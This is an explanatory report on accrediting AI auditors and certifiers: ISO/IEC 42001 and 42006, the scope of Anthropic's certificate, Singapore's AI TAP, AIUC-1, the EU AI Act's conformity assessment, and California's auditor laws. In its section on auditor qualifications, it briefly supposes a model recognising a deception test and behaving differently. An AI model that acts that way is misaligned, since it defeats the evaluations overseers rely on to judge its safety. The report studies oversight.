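Accreditors evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. A team from other accreditors visits the accreditor's office, reads its files and watches its staff at work. Regional groups organise many of these evaluations and are evaluated themselves. The Inter-American Accreditation Cooperation's *International Recognition* describes how a team of independent peers examines a regional group's competence before the group gains formal recognition.

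Accreditors that pass can join a multilateral recognition arrangement, whose members accept each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS describes this as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A British buyer can therefore give certificates from ANAB-accredited and UKAS-accredited firms the same weight.

Accreditors evaluate one another, so they share a weakness with other professions that police themselves: an accreditor that writes a harsh report on another may receive a harsh report in return. But accreditors also share a reputation, and one lax member makes everyone's accreditations worth less.

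Until the end of 2025, two world bodies ran separate recognition arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with certifiers. According to Spain's national accreditor, ENAC, the two bodies decided in October 2019 to merge, legally established the new organisation in October 2024 and admitted its first members, including 156 accreditors, in 2025. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) announced that the new body had begun full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement.

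Little has changed so far for certificate holders. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes a phased transition during which the old marks remain valid and accredited firms continue under current requirements. The merger may matter more to AI later, because checking an AI system may well require both a laboratory and a certifier, and a single organisation now oversees the accreditation of both. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists the new organisation's remit, which ranges from laboratories and certifiers to biobanks.

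Companies can overstate what the IAF's arrangement does for them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that its AI management certificate is recognised as valid in every country with an IAF member. But a body could belong to the IAF without having passed peer evaluation and signed the arrangement. The arrangement also does not oblige regulators to accept a certificate, and European law has its own conditions.

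### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The AWS certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. According to an outline by the certifier Schellman, the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation must decide which of its activities the system covers and who is responsible for it. It must also assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

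An annex to the standard lists controls, such as keeping records of the data used to build a system. The organisation decides which ones it needs and records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for both inclusions and omissions. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has a sensible procedure and follows it. For example, Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, in a way that seems to have made it harder to reach. An auditor might ask who approved the new wording, whether anyone considered the risks of changing it, and where the company recorded the decision. If Anthropic had good answers, it would pass on this point. The auditor couldn't use the standard to conclude that the new threshold is too high, because the standard contains no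 threshold of its own.

Suppose that two developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. One refuses to release any model that succeeds in more than 1% of attempts, and the other allows 30%. If both have assessed the risk, documented the limit and kept to it, both can hold the certificate, so it isn't direct evidence of how a model behaves. It may be indirect evidence, since a company that records its decisions and follows up incidents should make fewer careless mistakes. But the company could still follow its procedures while building something dangerous.

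Anda Bologa writes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, that the certificate does not guarantee, for instance, that Claude cannot be misused or that Gemini is free from bias. Yet CEPA also calls it "AI's first global trust mark". Under the rules in NABCB's form, certifiers must forbid the use of their management-system marks on products, because buyers would take the mark as a judgement on the product. The mark can properly support trust only in the company's management.

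### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for auditors

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Certifiers then worked under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also apply to auditors of environmental management or food safety. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management, was not published until July 2025. BSI (2025) welcomed it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors, and said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them also developed AI. BSI sells both the standard and certification, so it had a commercial interest in the warning.

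NABCB's form prints the new requirements in red beside the old ones. Under them, an auditor needs:

- education equivalent to a university degree;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training, including on audits of AI management;
- experience from at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems in the previous five years.

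The audit team as a whole must know about risk assessment, bias and machine learning, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders normally need to have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough, so a team leader could qualify in 2026 with only information security audits.

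These are reasonable qualifications for checking that a process exists and works as described, but they are a poor match for the disputes that matter most at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone with three years in data protection and one in AI could establish that a test for deception took place and that the right manager signed it off, but would struggle to argue with the researchers who designed the test about whether a model could have recognised it and changed its behaviour.

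ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or contract the audit out to another organisation. It must carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its certified clients' revenue. According to a note in the standard, this cover is for failures in certification, not product liability.

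Before an audit, the certifier must ask the client what it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it cannot do an adequate audit without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Transluce has no such rule to rely on in its work with OpenAI, but it has promised to publish the refusals it receives. A certifier must keep nearly everything it learns from a client confidential, so someone relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may never find out that the auditors agreed to do without the source code.

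### Reading Anthropic's certificate

NABCB's form lists what a certificate must state under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which makes it possible to go through Anthropic's line by line.

The certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001:2023, so it covers Anthropic's management system. Anthropic's announcement (2025) goes a little further, calling the certification independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a procedure for such testing, but the certificate does not include the test results, so it does not show whether Claude behaves as intended.

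**Issuer.** Schellman Compliance issued it. Avani Desai, the critic of the White House accord, runs Schellman.

**Accreditor.** ANAB accredited Schellman but has not itself assessed Anthropic's management system.

The scope stated on the certificate determines how useful the certificate is to a given reader. Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" and lists no products. Its support site includes the certification in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API that other companies use to build on its models, and sends users of its consumer products to a different article. This suggests the scope but doesn't define it. Readers can get the certificate through Anthropic's Trust Center or ask Schellman, the certifier, which must give the status and scope of any client's certification on request, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

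An activity may fall outside a certificate's scope, or the company may have left a control out of its statement of applicability. Certificates issued under ISO/IEC 42006 must list the version of that statement they are based on, so a careful buyer would ask to see the statement. In Anthropic's case, the most important thing to check is whether the scope includes the training and internal use of unreleased models, where Apollo believes some of the worst risks arise.

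Anthropic announced the certificate on 13 January 2025. Certificates of this kind normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, so this one would be due for renewal around the beginning of 2028. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives 21 October 2025, but that is the date of the listing. Schellman issued the original certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 introduced new requirements for AI auditors in July 2025, so none of those requirements applied to the audit behind it.

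A reader may need several documents to find out exactly what a certificate covers. For one Google certificate, these are the certificate itself, an extract and a company manual. The certificate concerns quality management, not AI, but certifiers of both work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Google Cloud (2026) certificate leaves the details of each product area to separate extracts, one for Google Cloud Platform and one for Google Workspace. It also limits the certified system to what the manual defines, in a version that Google's own head of cloud certifications reviewed on 20 March 2026. The Google Cloud (2025) edition has the same structure and refers to a version reviewed a year earlier.

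Google's AI certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. These are customer products, and the certificate may not cover the research in which Google trains the Gemini models.

Even finding out who holds a certificate can be difficult. CEPA names OpenAI among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists information security and privacy audits for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate since, or CEPA may be mistaken. Customers can ask for the certificate or search the IAF's public database, where Google says its own certificate is listed.

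Several companies involved in supplying one AI product can each hold a certificate. AWS has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that at first covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. A-LIGN (2025) certified Automation Anywhere, an automation software company, for a scope that lists Bedrock among the outside sources of models in its products. A Claude model could therefore reach a customer through three certified companies, Anthropic, AWS and Automation Anywhere. Three sets of auditors would have examined how these companies manage AI, but none of the certificates would be a test of the model. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* accurately describes the certification as validation that AWS is "taking proactive steps" to manage risks.

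### Singapore accredits the testers

On 18 May 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of digital policy, announced a plan to accredit firms that test AI systems, called the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), would run it. The programme grew out of a scheme that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. That scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by the time of the announcement.

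A testing firm applies for accreditation in the services it claims to offer. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks those services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. When a firm renews, the foundation can assess it against updated requirements, which is sensible because testing methods may go out of date within a year.

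The foundation warns buyers that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee safety, does not cover later changes to the system, and may not cover risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. The programme is aimed at applications, such as a bank's chatbot, and was not designed to establish whether a new model could help to make a weapon.

The programme was due to start in the third quarter of 2026. AI Verify Foundation has since launched it and announced a first batch of accredited firms, though its summary of the launch does not name them. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that six organisations had shown interest by May, including PwC and the testing company Resaro. Showing interest does not mean a firm is accredited, so a buyer should check its current status with the foundation.

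AI TAP accreditation does not have the same international recognition as ANAB's. The foundation that grants it is not Singapore's national accreditor, which is the Singapore Accreditation Council, and the foundation's decisions do not fall under the accreditors' multilateral arrangement. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to possible customers. That may help a young industry, but it means the foundation promotes the firms it is supposed to judge.

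### AIUC-1 and its auditors

AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, involves more direct testing than ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, which holds accreditations for both, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't. AIUC's adversarial tests are meant to measure both. The non-profit research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory helped develop the standard, which AIUC updates every quarter.

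Auditors need accreditation from AIUC that is specific to AIUC-1. Sensiba received provisional accreditation during its witnessed audit, with full accreditation to follow once the audit was complete. Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, all established audit and security firms, were already AIUC-1 auditors when Sensiba joined them. In May 2025, ANAB had accredited Sensiba to certify AI management systems. AIUC is therefore not relying on its own judgement alone when it decides that an auditor is professional, but nobody outside AIUC has checked whether these firms are good at auditing AI agents against AIUC-1.

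| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI TAP | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | Experts from national standards bodies, through ISO and IEC | The AI Verify Foundation, drawing on IMDA guidelines | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Who accredits the assessors | A national accreditor, subject to peer evaluation | The AI Verify Foundation | AIUC |
| What the assessor examines | A company's management of AI | An AI application, for an agreed set of risks | An agent's code, settings and logs; AIUC tests its behaviour |
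| How often the requirements change | Every several years | As the foundation refines them | Quarterly |

### When the scheme owner accredits its own auditors

AIUC and the AI Verify Foundation are scheme owners, which write the rules of a programme and decide who may assess under it. A national accreditor usually has no stake in the success of any one certificate, but a scheme owner relies on auditors to sign up clients. If AIUC suspended a large audit firm for sloppy work, it would lose a sales channel and draw attention to faulty certificates bearing its name. The foundation's programme, AI TAP, charges no fees, which removes one incentive to be lenient, but the foundation still wants it to grow.

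Because AIUC controls both the standard and the accreditation, there is also no one to check its work as an accreditor. ANAB has to satisfy evaluators from other accreditors that its assessments are thorough, but an outsider who suspects that AIUC's witnessed audits are too lenient has no equivalent body to turn to. AIUC could also lower its requirements for auditors while changing what they have to check, and outsiders might find it hard to tell that the audits had become less rigorous.

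Defenders of private schemes reply that national accreditors are too slow for AI. The dates partly support them. ISO and IEC published their AI management standard in December 2023. ANAB granted its first accreditation for it in September 2024, according to Sensiba, but CEPA reports that UKAS did not accredit its first certifier, BSI, until January 2026, more than two years after publication. AIUC would have updated its standard about eight times in that period. A buyer deciding this month whether to let an AI agent handle customer refunds cannot wait that long.

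Nine months at ANAB is not an absurd delay. Much of the slowness comes from writing international standards, and a private owner can avoid that by writing its own standard while leaving accreditation to others. In the food industry, private organisations write and update their own certification schemes, and many require certifiers to be accredited by a national accreditor that takes part in the multilateral arrangement. AIUC could do the same, keeping its quarterly updates and adversarial tests while ANAB or UKAS checked the auditors.

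That solution has drawbacks. The accreditor would need assessors who understand attacks on AI agents, and they are scarce and expensive. It would also have to keep up with a standard that changes four times a year. ANAB's early start on ISO/IEC 42001 had a drawback too, since it accredited certifiers before there were any specific rules on what an AI auditor should know. A scheme owner that had to pay for losses caused by certified agents, as an insurer does, would have its own strong reason to keep auditors strict. That might make up for some of the missing independence, but only for harms that lead to a claim.

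## When does a certificate count in European law?

Anthropic, AWS and Google hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these do not give a company the right to sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act, a certificate has legal effect only if a notified body issues it after following a procedure in the Act. Most high-risk systems will not need one, because their providers will assess the systems themselves and sign a declaration. The Act has no certificate for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

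*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI that the Act lists by use, such as emotion recognition or the screening of job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in a copy of the Act.

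### How a system becomes high risk

Suppose a company has developed cameras that read shoppers' emotions from their faces and wants to sell them to supermarkets. It must first find out whether the system is high risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act.

An AI system is high risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires a third party to assess that product. It is also high risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists 25 uses in eight areas. Emotion recognition is on the list, so the shop cameras are high risk.

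The answer depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to do. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that, under its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission would look for that intention in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company could not describe its cameras as visitor counters in the manual and as emotion readers in its advertisements. For products, the Commission also considers what would happen if the AI failed. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion, even if its maker had only efficiency in mind. The Omnibus has since added a similar rule to Article 6.

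A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can declare it exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment a person will make. Software that converts CVs into a common format could be exempt. A listed system that profiles people is always high risk, so software that ranks applicants could not be exempt.

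No outsider approves an exemption before the system goes on sale. The provider writes down its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and shows the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. The original Act required the public entry to include a short summary of the grounds, but the Omnibus deleted that requirement. The public will see which of the four conditions a provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies, so a rejected job applicant, for example, will find it harder to spot a weak claim to an exemption. Authorities can reclassify a system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but the fines will deter this only if the authorities check often enough.

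### What the presumption of conformity does

A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The wording is general. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable but sets no limit on that risk.

Standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Article 40 then requires authorities to presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

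The presumption affects who has to prove what. If an inspector doubts the shop cameras' logs and the company has followed a harmonised standard on logging, the inspector has to show what is wrong. If the company has used its own method, it has to convince the inspector that the method is good enough. Following a standard on logging doesn't protect the company against a complaint about biased training data.

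ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification to it creates no presumption of conformity. The only harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management, and its effect may be weaker than BSI's description suggests. For high-risk systems, Article 40 ties the presumption to the requirements for the system itself, which the European Commission's request for standards identifies as Articles 9 to 15. The duty to run a quality management system is a provider obligation under Article 17. The Omnibus refers to a presumption for both system requirements and provider obligations when it calls for further standards, and the Commission has listed EN 18286 under the Act, so authorities will probably accept the presumption for Article 17. But the standard cannot support a presumption that the cameras are accurate.

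### Who assesses the system

Article 43 determines whether the provider may assess its own system. For Annex III, the position is as follows.

| Area in Annex III | Listed uses | Who assesses the system before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | The provider |
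| Education | 4 | The provider |
| Employment | 2 | The provider |
| Essential services, including benefits and credit | 4 | The provider |
| Law enforcement | 5 | The provider |
| Migration and border control | 4 | The provider |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | The provider |

A notified body can be necessary for only three of the 25 uses: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. For the other 22, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation and decides whether they comply. An AI system that helps an authority decide who receives welfare benefits can go into use without any outside assessment, although the Commission has the power to change this.

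Even makers of biometric systems can assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission can write if the standards bodies don't produce the standards. With only EN 18286 in place, the shop-camera company would need a notified body. Each further standard that CEN and CENELEC finish brings it closer to being able to assess itself. BSI and DEKRA are therefore preparing for a market that could shrink soon after it opens, unless customers want outside certificates even when the law doesn't require them.

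Systems already on sale also get an exemption. If the company lawfully sells its first cameras before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

When a notified body assesses a system, it has stronger rights than the evaluators at OpenAI. It can examine the full training and test data where relevant, and it can require more tests or run its own. If other methods have failed to settle a question, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. A provider that denies a notified body what it needs will not get a certificate.

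The provider normally chooses the notified body. If the cameras were for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities or for an EU institution, a public supervisory authority would act as the notified body. The Omnibus adds another exception. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is in charge and gives the work to a notified body. The notified body then acts for the Commission, which can take the work away immediately if it is done badly, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

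AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Where that law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they may do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk product remains high risk even if its manufacturer chooses self-assessment.

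### From certificate to sale

A certificate from a notified body is valid for the period specified in it, up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend the certificate after a reassessment. If the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The provider can appeal.

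Once the shop-camera company has its certificate, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. It adds the CE mark, followed by the notified body's identification number. If a biometric system has the mark but no number, its provider did the assessment. The company then registers the cameras in the EU database and can start selling them. The public cannot see the section of the database that lists police and migration systems.

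### How a notified body gains and loses its status

A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own member state. It usually supports the application with an accreditation certificate, but it may submit other evidence. The authority checks that the firm is independent, competent, secure and insured. Like a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006, a notified body may not advise the companies it assesses. It also may not help to design or sell the systems.

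The application must list the kinds of AI the firm wants to assess, using codes introduced by the Omnibus. A firm that wanted to assess the shop cameras would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it isn't. DEKRA's accreditation can therefore speed up its designation but cannot replace it. Bodies outside the EU can qualify only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

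The notifying authority continues to supervise the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate if it has reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the member state does not act when asked, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. This oversight matters because a national authority may be reluctant to discipline a large local employer, and because notified bodies make mistakes, as regulators saw in the litigation over one that had certified a maker of faulty breast implants.

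If a notified body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months. An authority must first confirm that the certified systems pose no risk, and another notified body must agree in writing to take responsibility for those systems.

### What was ready by December 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate notified bodies and those that supervise the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, nine had named both by 17 June 2026, 12 had made some progress and six had named neither. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that notified bodies for medical devices blame slow member states for delays. Since BSI and DEKRA had not announced designations by October, the number of notified bodies for AI was probably close to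 zero. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies, which is the authoritative count.

The Omnibus temporarily allows a notified body under existing product law, such as medical device law, to assess AI in products against the AI requirements if its independence and competence have already passed the relevant checks. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus's preamble describes this as a power that lasts 18 months, so it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. But the article sets a deadline only for applying, so a body that has applied can argue that it may continue.

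Standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, notes that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development for their AI committee, but the published standards include reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. Only EN 18286 has a reference in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of a standard on quality management.

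Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October, three months later. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries give publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the draft cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the draft logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). If the logging standard appears on time and the Commission again needs three months, providers will have three months to apply it before the biometric rules start. A further delay would leave them dependent on notified bodies, of which there may be very few.

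### When a general-purpose model poses systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Notified bodies have no role under these rules. The Commission supervises the developers through the AI Office and has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties.

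Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception because its particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification.

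The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. After six months the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it gives new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

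Outsiders can check an amount of computation more easily than a company's judgement about danger, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can change the threshold by revising a policy. But the class has no levels, so a model that barely exceeds 10²⁵ operations has the same legal status as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber risk.

Providers of models in the class must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need an outsider to certify that they have done so.

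### What the Code of Practice gives its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer, while Meta refused.

Until harmonised standards exist, signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Other providers have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Signing therefore saves a company from having to justify its whole approach, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus's preamble describes the Code's legal effect as "limited". The AI Office can still conclude that a signatory has tested a model badly.

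The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. European Parliament Research points out that only standards can give a presumption of conformity, and that by October the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

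The Code's safety and security chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can do without them if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

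The exception for similar models could matter a great deal, because a company that releases a model every two months has many chances to argue that it applies. Anthropic already compares new models with old ones in its system cards. The Code sets conditions for such comparisons, but the company makes the argument first and the AI Office can only question it. The company also chooses the evaluators, and does not need approval from an accreditor or a government.

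Signatories must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. Much of the assurance can come from the company's internal auditors.

### Should private standards have legal force?

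CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but their standards can determine whether a company satisfies a public law. Critics argue that this hands political decisions to committees that voters cannot remove. Product standards have long dealt with matters such as the strength of a cable, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Somebody has to decide how many wrong matches by a facial recognition system are acceptable, and whether it matters if most of them affect one ethnic group. Engineering expertise is enough to measure the error rate, but not to decide what rate the public should tolerate.

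The courts have accepted part of this criticism. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although people normally had to buy them. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the 2024 ruling in a later decision on medical device standards, noting that people may request access to harmonised standards under the EU's rules on public documents. That helps people read the finished text, but they may still not know who argued for what in the committee.

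Pressure to finish the AI standards has made the objection stronger. National members normally comment on a draft and later vote formally on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that they will skip the vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome, and deal with the comments in the next version. A consumer group could therefore point out a real flaw in time and still see the standard published with that flaw, and the standard would have legal force if the Commission accepted it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and note that all national members and stakeholders can still comment.

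Defenders of the system reply that CEN and CENELEC do not make the final decision. When the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission about its role, the Commission answered that it assesses each standard and publishes a reference to it only if the assessment is positive. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object. Consumers also have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission's staff could hardly write dozens of technical standards alone, and without standards small companies would have to guess what the Act requires.

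Defenders also say that standards are voluntary. That is less convincing for biometric systems, whose makers have to pay a notified body if they ignore the standards. The Commission's review is a better answer, but the Commission also needs the standards quickly, after two missed deadlines and a postponement of the law.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to be more open. She cannot force it to comply. But CEN and CENELEC have not yet finished the risk management standard, in which they must give some meaning to "acceptable" risk, so a change now could still let outsiders see how they do it.

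## How would US states and Congress approve AI auditors?

The EU requires outside assessment for a few kinds of AI but has hardly any bodies ready to do it. California has begun instead with rules for AI auditors. In September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, neither of which requires AI companies to hire an auditor. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets them apply for a higher status, designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers.

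### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text of the law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its own safety framework would probably count, because SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. A test of whether a model can write malware probably would not count, because it examines the model and not the company's controls. METR's work inside Anthropic could include both, so METR might need to register for only part of a project.

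The auditor files its contact details, its accreditations and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require the agency to judge the applicant's competence, so an auditor with a poor method could get a registration number if it described the method candidly.

Most of the law concerns what auditors do after they register. They may not audit their own work, or a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them only while they are working on the audit.

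An audit report must describe every deficiency the auditor found and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants get easier terms. If they follow their profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, and also its rules on reports as long as the report covers the required subjects. An accounting firm such as Sensiba could use this route if it holds a California permit.

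The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for any violation, after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix it or contest the removal. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the agency passes the complaint to the state's accountancy board, which investigates. The law sets no fine of its own, and the threat of removal does little to deter someone who never registered.

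Registration may also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency may charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small research lab might not. The agency could set lower fees, but the legislature would have to make up the difference.

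### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final text, under which the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for IVOs. It has to consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise;
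- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management ties to it.

The criteria apply to an AI system or model "in operation", and the agency will have to decide whether that includes a model that only the developer's own staff use.

The fee rule allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates. It may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report. Free goods are harder to classify. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The credits were neither a fee nor conditional on the findings, but they were still a financial relationship between an investigator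 and the company under investigation. SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether such relationships affect an IVO's judgement, but leaves it to work out the details.

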